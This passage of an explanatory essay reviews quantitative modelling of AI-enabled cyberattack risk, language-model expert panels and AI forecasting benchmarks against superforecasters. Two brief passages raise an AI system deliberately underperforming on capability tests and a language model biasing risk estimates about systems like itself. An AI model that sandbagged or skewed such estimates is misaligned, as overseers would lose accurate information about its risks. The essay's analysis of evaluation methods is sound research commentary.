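Carlsmith had to judge his premises without past cases, because no AI system has disempowered humanity. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so analysts of cyberattack have some records of how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and their collaborators have combined such records with expert judgement in the most developed quantitative method for AI risk so far. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. The main result for each kind is an expected annual loss in dollars, not the probability of a catastrophe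 above a fixed threshold.

### From past attacks to an expected loss

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The researchers counted 560 possible combinations and chose nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They preferred attacks that were already common. They left out attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine scenarios can't show how much AI helps attackers in general.

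Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. The chance of success depends on steps such as getting into a network, spreading through it and encrypting the files. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and joined them with "and" and "or" gates like those in a reactor fault tree. They added a "choice" gate for cases where taking one route rules out the others. For example, a thief can send stolen data out through the network or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but may not risk doing both.

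The researchers then estimated each factor's baseline, meaning its value when attackers get no useful help from AI. They used statistics from security companies, police and government agencies, many of them from the previous two or three years. These statistics are incomplete because attackers seldom reveal their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, although large planted errors are easier to spot than small accidental ones.

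The expected loss is the product of the four factors. Suppose 10 criminal groups each make 100 attempts a year, 33% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is then $330 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 12, the attempts per group to 150, the success rate to 59% and the damage per success to $1.1 million, the loss rises to about $1.17 billion a year, roughly three and a half times as much.

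### How benchmark results enter the model

To estimate changes like these, the method uses AI systems' results on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked about five from each benchmark. They then asked experts to imagine an AI system that nearly always solves a given task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. The question was how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to complete a particular step of the attack.

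The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They discussed their answers and then revised them. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each final answer and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew one value for every factor and combined them. Each run took all its values from the same expert, so an expert who expected AI to help attackers a great deal produced consistently high results, which another expert's low estimates didn't offset.

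No data directly link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so this step relies entirely on expert judgement. Phishing depends on social engineering, or tricking people into giving access, but neither benchmark tests this. The experts therefore had to use a system's results on programming and security tasks to estimate how well it would deceive an employee.

The definition of current ability also matters. The researchers used a success rate of 12.5% to represent the best AI systems of October 2025 on BountyBench. Lorenz and Fritz list this as the share of vulnerabilities that an AI agent detected. The same agent exploited 47.5% and repaired 90%. Detection may well be the right measure for an attacker who has to find a new weakness, but it gives a much lower starting point than exploitation.

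Collecting estimates from experts can take weeks or months. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They disagreed most about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, and the disagreement grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for attacks without AI and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it.

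### A chain of five steps

A small improvement at each step is enough to raise the success rate from 33% to 59% in the example above. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the attacker succeeds at each one 80% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. If AI raises the success rate at each step by an eighth, to 90%, the whole attack succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, which is nearly twice as often.

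The steps of a real attack are correlated, because a company with weak passwords is likely to have weak monitoring too. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time against the weak half of targets and 65% of the time against the strong half. The average per step is still 80%, but 44% of attacks succeed. If AI raises the two rates to 98% and 82%, the average rises to 90%, and 64% of attacks succeed. In the most extreme case, every step works against some targets and none works against the rest.

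| How the steps are related | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 59% | 1.8 |
| Half the targets weak, half strong | 44% | 64% | 1.4 |
| All succeed or all fail | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |

An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore underestimate how many attacks succeed and overestimate how much AI adds. Experts should estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, as in Carlsmith's argument, and Murray and colleagues ask their experts to do this. But an expert who pictures an average company at every step will still give 80% each time, even though in the mixed example the fifth step succeeds 90% of the time once the first four have.

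When the factors are positively correlated, multiplying their averages gives too low an estimate. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little, so that 10 groups attack with a 40% success rate, or a lot, so that 30 groups attack with an 80% success rate. If each group makes one attempt, the average number of successes is 14, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives only 12. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not measure this correlation, though easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

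A mistake about the AI system's ability would affect every factor at once. If testers fail to bring out the system's full ability, or if the system deliberately performs below it, the benchmark score will be too low, and so will the estimates that depend on it. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty, if included in the models, would outweigh all the others.

### The Bayesian-network alternative

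Jackson and colleagues compare this method with one that some of them proposed earlier, which uses a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. In the example with weak and strong targets, the network would have a variable for the target's defences and an arrow from it to each of the five steps. An analyst who learned that the attacker had completed one step could raise the probability that the target was weak, and with it the probability of each of the other steps.

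SaferAI's researchers also use a Bayesian network, so the two methods differ mainly in what they include in it. The SaferAI models follow one kind of attack from start to finish and, for simplicity, leave out most shared causes. The alternative represents the wider system, including defences and other safeguards, and estimates the probability that an AI-enabled threat will cross a preset limit. Crossing the limit could trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

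The wider network represents shared causes and defences better, but it needs many more probabilities. An event with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations, and a probability for each can't be estimated from past attacks. A standard network also can't contain loops, even though attackers and defenders constantly react to each other. Even a simple model has many possible correlations, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence. That assumption is a known source of error, but if nobody can estimate the correlations, adding them may only introduce an unknown error in its place.

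### Language models in the experts' place

Because human experts were scarce, the SaferAI researchers used them only for the scenario of ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, they used a panel of five runs of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given the description of a different cybersecurity specialist. They also ran the panel on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the human experts'.

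Murray and colleagues report that the panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. They do not say whether these are percentage points or proportions. If the human experts gave a step a 20% chance, a gap of six percentage points would put the panel's estimate at 14% or 26%, while a gap of 6% of the human estimate would put it at about 19% or 21%. The match is close either way. The panel's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human estimates, by up to 70%. As a result, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the panel did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

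The panel's members also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Agreement among five experts would normally be some reason for confidence, but these were five runs of one language model, so they probably made most of the same mistakes.

A more obvious fault was that the panel's risk estimates sometimes fell as the imagined AI system became more capable. Under the instructions, the more capable system could also do all the easier tasks, so the estimates should never have fallen. The ranking of tasks may partly explain this, since a task ranked as harder may be less relevant to the attack. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to give steadily rising estimates.

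In seven of the nine scenarios, the risk was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, with the largest proportional increase for phishing by amateurs. The risk fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The panel's explanations suggested that current AI tools could slow or mislead skilled attackers, but much of the fall may have come from how the panel stated its uncertainty.

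For open-ended quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. Suppose the most likely baseline damage from an attack is $0.5 million and the range is $0.1 million to $5 million, which gives an average of about $1.2 million. If the panel then estimates that the most likely damage with AI is $0.6 million and the range is $0.3 million to $0.9 million, the average is $0.6 million. The most likely damage has risen by a fifth, but the average has fallen by about half, only because the panel left out the expensive attacks. Murray and colleagues found that the panel often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. They present the results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

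### Tests of a language-model panel against known answers

Agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy when nobody knows the right answer. Lorenz and Fritz, who had also worked on the SaferAI models, therefore tested language-model panels on quantities they could check. Their method, Scalable Delphi, uses five runs of a language model as the panel in a Delphi process. Each run receives the same evidence but a different expert role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons, and another run acts as mediator between rounds.

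The researchers used only the opening round for the test with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the missing rate. The table shows the results for two leading models of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Errors are in percentage points, and the last column gives the error from predicting the average of the other agents' results.

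| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation, error | Opus 4.1: correlation, error | Error of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 5.7 | 0.95, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 4.5 | 0.98, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 5.6 | 0.93, 4.9 | 16.7 |

Memory of published results probably doesn't explain this accuracy. BountyBench and CyberGym, a larger set of tasks on software vulnerabilities, came out after both models' training data ended. When the researchers asked the models for the Cybench results without showing them any others, the errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1.

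The panels relied heavily on knowing which agents they were assessing. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. The correlation can turn negative because removing a high result lowers the average of those that remain, so a panel that guesses near the average will guess slightly low when the answer is high. Restoring the description of the benchmark barely helped, but restoring the agents' names recovered most of the accuracy. The panels were evidently using knowledge of how capable each agent was, as a human expert would.

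The panel members were less reliable at judging their own uncertainty. The true value fell within their plausible ranges in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This is not strictly a failure of calibration, because Lorenz and Fritz had not asked for ranges with a fixed probability, such as the 90% ranges in Cooke's tests of experts. But a risk model that used these ranges would usually understate the uncertainty.

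These tests also provide little evidence of how well the panel would estimate the probability of rare events. Most of the success rates were well above zero, and the panel could compare each agent with about ten to twenty others. An error of about five percentage points is small for a rate of 30%, but if the true chance of a disaster is 0.01%, an estimate of 5% is 500 times too high. On CyberGym, the largest calibration error came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent shown to the panel. Estimating the risk from a future AI system requires the same kind of extrapolation, but much further beyond the known results.

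### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts with language models. In one of these studies, led by Murray, two human panels estimated the chance that attackers could develop working malware with help from AI systems of increasing ability, from a baseline of 25% without AI. The two panels' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's answers were only 5.0 points from one panel's, so they must have been at least 11.6 points from the other's. A language-model panel can therefore match human experts about as well as they match one another, but this is a low standard because the human panels disagreed so much.

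The second comparison used SaferAI's ransomware scenario. The models' estimates were again close to the human experts' for probabilities, but not always for quantities. The table gives the median estimates for the most capable AI system in the scenario.

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
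| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate of the total, but the two language models' products differ by a factor of about 19. The same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement and competition between criminals, appear in both models' written reasons, so those reasons cannot explain the difference. In the SaferAI comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts, while here Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones, so no single correction would fix both.

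A disagreement about ransom payments had a clearer cause, the wording of the question. The background material gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and their average payment ($550,000). The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five members of each language-model panel started from 30% of that, or $165,000, the average over all successful attacks. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, every language-model panelist started within 6% of $550,000.

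They treat $550,000 as the intended starting point, but the original question asked for the average over all successful attacks, so the models' reading was arguably more literal. If a risk model doesn't apply the 30% elsewhere, the human experts' reading would make the expected ransom more than three times too high. The same ambiguity might explain part of the SaferAI result, since the largest gap that Murray and colleagues report for quantities is 70%, and $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000. This is only a guess, because the two teams tested different language models.

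Discussion made the problem worse in one panel. The only Opus 4.1 member that had started from $550,000 first estimated $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after discussion showed that it was an outlier. The corresponding member of the GPT-5.1 panel kept its figure and wrote that the others were probably answering a different question. Discussion generally made panel members agree more without making them more independent. It narrowed the gap between estimates from different roles on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the gap between different models in the same role only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Disagreement between models is therefore a better sign of uncertainty than disagreement between five roles played by one model.

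The third study was a well-known 2019 survey of 22 specialists on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The language models might have seen its results in training, but their answers still differed from the human ones, and nobody can yet say which are right. For 2050 with strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half of the human panel's 120. For 2300, Opus 4.1 was close to the human median while GPT-5.1 was still near half of it, and the two models' answers differed by a factor of 2.6.

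Language-model panels are at least easy to consult again. GPT-5.1's answers for the ransomware scenario cost about $11 and took 11 minutes. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the sea-level survey with GPT-5.1 after adding ice-sheet observations made after 2018, and its medians fell by 11 to 28%. The median for 2300 with strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The new data covered only a few years and showed ice loss close to its earlier trend, so lowering the 2300 median by 237 millimetres might be an overreaction. Lorenz and Fritz don't say whether the size of the change is right.

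### Missing routes, changing defences and validation

Making estimates cheaper can't correct a risk model that leaves out important routes to harm. SaferAI's researchers set the probability of success by any unlisted route to zero, and they excluded combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. AI might make such attacks possible, but the method has trouble with them because the baseline number of attackers is zero, and zero multiplied by any increase is still zero. Murray and colleagues argue that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary losses but less so for extreme ones.

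Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that many current models may give only a lower bound on total risk. The estimates are too low because they omit unlisted routes, and the treatment of damage may lower them further. A few attacks probably account for much of the total loss, but the experts estimated only the average damage and their uncertainty about it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the extreme losses separately.

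Other omissions could make the estimates too high. In the nine models, attackers get better AI but defences stay the same, although companies will also use AI to find and repair weaknesses. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers can get around developers' safeguards, which would overstate the risk if the safeguards improved. An attack can last for weeks while both sides change tactics, and a fixed chain of steps cannot represent this well.

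Baselines will also become harder to find as AI becomes an ordinary part of computer crime, because fewer recent attacks will have been made without it. Incident records seldom show whether the attackers used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure AI's contribution only through experiments in which some participants have AI and others don't.

Such experiments could test one step of a model at a time, as the laboratory trial in biology did for one of Righetti's inputs. Some predictions about real attacks can also be tested. One of the SaferAI models implies that ransomware groups that both steal and encrypt data will attack substantially more often once AI systems can complete every BountyBench task. Murray and colleagues think security companies should be able to see the increase. If it doesn't appear, the model is probably wrong. An increase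 would be weaker evidence for the model, because crime, defences and AI are all changing at once.

There is still no agreed standard for deciding when a risk model is good enough. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly loss but agree on which defence would reduce it most, and that may be all a security team needs. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if both relied on the same benchmark scores or the same language model. Using language models as experts also creates a problem because they would be estimating risks from systems like themselves. A more capable language model might recognise what the estimates are for and bias them.

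Legal demands for risk estimates came before any agreement on how to make them. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks signatories that develop the most advanced models to model and estimate risks using "state of the art" methods, which it does not define. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers' own safety frameworks mostly set limits in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. American aviation rules, by contrast, require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

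A numerical limit on risk would make developers' claims easier to compare and dispute, but a lower bound on a system's risk can't show that the system is within the limit. The result could also depend on which panel estimates the risk. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts sometimes expected an increase more than ten times as large as the language models did, so the same AI system could be well within a limit according to the language models and far over it according to the human experts.

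## AI forecasters scored against people on ordinary questions

Researchers could compare the language-model panels' estimates of cyberattack risk with those of human experts, but not with the true risk. AI forecasters also answer ordinary questions that resolve within weeks or months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and researchers can score those answers against what happened. In 2024 skilled people were clearly better at such questions. By the summer of 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as skilled people, though critics dispute how fair some of the comparisons are.

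### How an AI forecaster reaches a probability

Suppose the question is whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. A system might break this into smaller questions, such as whether the company has hired banks and how long other companies took to file after hiring theirs. It then searches for recent news, makes several forecasts and combines them.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two leading systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Cassi AI's system writes sub-questions and search queries, discards old or irrelevant results, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model examines their reasoning and gives a final answer. A language model reviews that answer if it is far from the probability implied by the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. The AI company xAI used a much simpler method, giving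 its Grok model search and programming tools and averaging eight of its forecasts. The two systems tied in January 2026.

Several forecasts are necessary because a single run may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search independently, and a supervisor looks for points on which they disagree and runs further searches to settle them. When the team simply asked a language model to read all the forecasts and choose a final probability, the model gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average.

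The last step in many systems is recalibration. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, so a model might forecast 60% when 85% would be right. A standard correction, Platt scaling, converts each probability to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), multiplies it by a factor fitted to past questions, sometimes adds a constant, and converts the result back to a probability. With a factor of 1.5 and no constant, 70% becomes 78% and 10% becomes 3.6%. The developer Cassi omits this step because it finds recent language models broadly well calibrated.

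### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main public comparison of AI forecasters with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are data questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. For these, the forecasters also see the market price from ten days before their answers are due.

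The superforecasters and the newest AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier set. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the market's squared error on the day the forecasts were due. If the market gave 80% to an event that happened, its squared error was 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% had a squared error of 0.01 and receives an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Data questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

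For its leaderboard, the institute turns Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always answers 50% gets 50.

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions and came first. The median member of the public came second, ahead of every AI system, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. In January 2026 Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 on the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, a gap equal to about a year of AI progress by the team's estimate. They projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

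Forecasters expected AI to take longer to beat the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a survey of the LEAP panel, published in February 2026, in which the median predicted year was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. Its one-sided p-value for overall accuracy was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14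 and 0.16.

A high p-value can come from a real tie or from too little data, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. The 95% interval around their adjusted score on those questions extends about 0.017 in each direction, as much as their overall lead in January. The institute acknowledges that the intervals overlap considerably and says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

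Early rankings can also be misleading. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only data questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that three of the four had fallen below them by April, as more questions resolved. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that board. That is harder to dismiss as chance, although many of these systems are probably similar.

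### The objection to a human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison is between improving machines and a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute also lists the age of the human baseline among its own caveats. The difficulty adjustment has to cover a longer period each month. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Teams did better than individuals in the original Good Judgment Project's experiments.

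Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute values market questions because they often require judgement about novel events, but two of its examples are whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The company considers these to be data questions, unlike the geopolitical questions its clients ask, for which there is little data.

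The institute plans to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. These should solve the problem of the existing forecasts' age, but Good Judgment doubts that they will solve the other problems if the superforecasters again work alone.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate series of tests that avoids several of these problems. Each season, ten "Pros", chosen for their records on the site, answer some of the same questions as the AI forecasters, or bots. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days per question and could discuss it with one another, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It then compared the two teams' combined forecasts.

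The score for a question with fixed options is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1 means about 1% less. The table combines the earlier results with the latest ones, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The interval for summer 2026 is a rough calculation from the published p-value of 0.935, assuming about 100 questions.

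| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Pros have been ahead every time, but in 2026 their lead almost disappeared. The intervals for both 2026 seasons rule out an average human lead as large as those in 2025. These results are better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's, because the people worked in teams on the same questions at the same time. However, the bots answered in the last hour and a half before each question closed, so they may have had slightly newer information.

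Individual Pros kept more of an advantage over individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Adding weaker bots to the bot team lowered its score. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Good Judgment's other evidence is a Financial Times comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve decisions. The AI system matched the market and, according to its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters did better. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the cut favours the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, and a forecast of 100% would have received an infinitely bad log score if rates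 had not been cut. Their longer record on these decisions is stronger evidence, but it covers one narrow subject.

### The September 2026 Metaculus Cup

AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to the public. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants. It was the first time an AI system had won. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread to at least five people who had not been on board.

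Jeffrey Liang, a hobbyist in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars in computing and data. His system beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. An effective AI forecaster is probably now fairly easy to build, and luck probably still has a large effect on the order at the top. The ten best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament were also too close to separate, which supports both conclusions.

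The Cup is weaker evidence of how AI compares with the best human forecasters than the matches against the Pros, because anyone can enter and the entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Competitors also earn points for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which suits a program that can answer every question and update its forecasts day and night. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. A year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

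He attributes the change mainly to the systems' capacity for research. An AI forecaster can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official documents, so it could calculate base rates where a person would have to guess. He still sees systems make mistakes with probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters notice.

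### How much comes from the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, a forecaster can do well by repeating the price it was given. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) analyzes 423,396 resolved forecasts to see how many forecasters added any information beyond the price.

Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for running 527 tests. Dominus describes this as doing worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. That later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the price in the prompt, so the test was somewhat harsh. The price in the prompt is a fairer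 standard, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard (75%) scored no better than someone who had copied it.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market reliably. Their adjusted scores were −0.022 and −0.017, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were always the human comparison, but less convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute had chosen it for ranking first on largely the same questions.

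The adjusted scores also show that AI systems really improved. In April 2026 superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the published index, but by August they trailed Cassi's system by 75.6 to 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed. Their index fell because newer market questions were harder and the index includes average difficulty. Calculating backwards from the index puts the best AI system in April about 0.002 behind the market and Cassi's system in August 0.022 ahead of it.

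ForecastBench also ran its own language models, without added tools, both with and without the market price. Their median index without the price was 51.5, barely above the 50 for answering 50% to every question. Seeing the price raised the median to 68.1, still below the 70.9 for copying the price unchanged. Because these models could not search for information, the comparison exaggerates how much the best systems depend on the market. The human forecasters also saw the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning. But a market price was available for half of the benchmark, and forecasters would not have that help on a question without an active market.

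Alur and colleagues found some evidence that their system's forecasts added information rather than merely copying market prices. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone.

### Backtests and leaked answers

Developers often use backtests, in which an AI system forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before a chosen date. A backtest takes hours instead of months, but the answer can leak if the language model learned the outcome in training or if a search returns an article that was updated after that date.

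Even a small leak of answers into search results can decide a close comparison. In one backtest, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. If a system's true score were 0.115 and a leak revealed the answer to one question in 20, its score would fall to about 0.109, enough to beat the superforecasters. The team found leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested the system on 64 live questions, but these were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

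Phan and colleagues made an earlier claim on even weaker evidence. Their system scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better), but only after its forecasts were recalibrated and the crowd's were not. Without recalibration the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal check on other questions failed to reproduce the result.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, took more precautions against leaked answers. He chose language models whose training data ended before the test dates, filtered searches by date, used another model to remove leaks and blocked websites that would reveal the answers. An audit still flagged information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the search results. If a forecast uses 20 results and leaks are independent, about 26% of forecasts would include at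 least one flagged result, though many flagged results would not give away the answer.

Murphy's system keeps a summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open, and revises it after every search. He compared it with three leading systems and a baseline that used no language model on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. For market questions the baseline repeated the market price, and for data questions it gave the past frequency for that type of question.

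The baseline scored 69.9 on the index and Murphy's system scored 73.3. It was the only one of the four systems to beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin overall. Most of its lead came from data questions, and its 2.3-point lead on market questions could have been due to chance.

The other systems may have been better than this suggests. Grok answered only half of the questions, and its results did not differ significantly from those of Murphy's system on the questions both answered. The three systems were also versions from before the July 2026 announcement. And a developer who tests his own method has more chances to tune it than his rivals have to tune theirs.

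Backtests can favour newer models even when no answers leak. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, notes that a language model with more recent training data has more information about the news around the test dates and can search more effectively. The live ForecastBench and Metaculus tests avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due.

### Short horizons and small probabilities

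These results come from short-range questions. In Murphy's test the data questions resolved after 7, 30 or 90 days, and the Metaculus Cup lasted four months. The questions also usually concern subjects with plenty of news and past cases. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, believes people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI matches top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but counts conditional, causal and long-range questions as still open.

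There is also very little evidence on small probabilities. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, but Dominus combines the two ends in one group. None of the ForecastBench or Metaculus analyses described above scores AI forecasters separately on events priced below 5%. Dominus finds that the average forecaster did worst relative to the market when the price was close to 0 or 100%, though the difference was much smaller among the best forecasters. Hedging towards 50% could explain the average forecaster's result, but it is also hard to improve on a price that is nearly always right.

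Some systems can't express a very small probability. When a run of Murphy's system submits a forecast, the software raises anything below 2% to 2% and lowers anything above 98% to 98%. This is sensible for ordinary questions, but it would turn both one in a thousand and one in a million into a forecast of 2%.

Recalibration causes the opposite problem. A factor of 1.5 moves a forecast of 70% only to 78%, but it turns 1% into 0.1% and 0.01% into 0.0001%. Developers fit the factor mainly to improve scores on ordinary questions, where errors in very low probabilities barely affect the score. A correction that works well on those questions could therefore make forecasts of rare events wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred without anyone noticing.

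ForecastBench could already test part of this range. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.2% chance to events whose true chance is 2%. By the same calculation as for accidents, the results of about 106 independent questions of this kind would favour the correct forecast by 20 to 1 on average. Some AI systems have answered around 3,000 resolved market questions, about half of them priced near 0 or 100%. That is probably enough for a useful test at this level, even if many of the questions are related.

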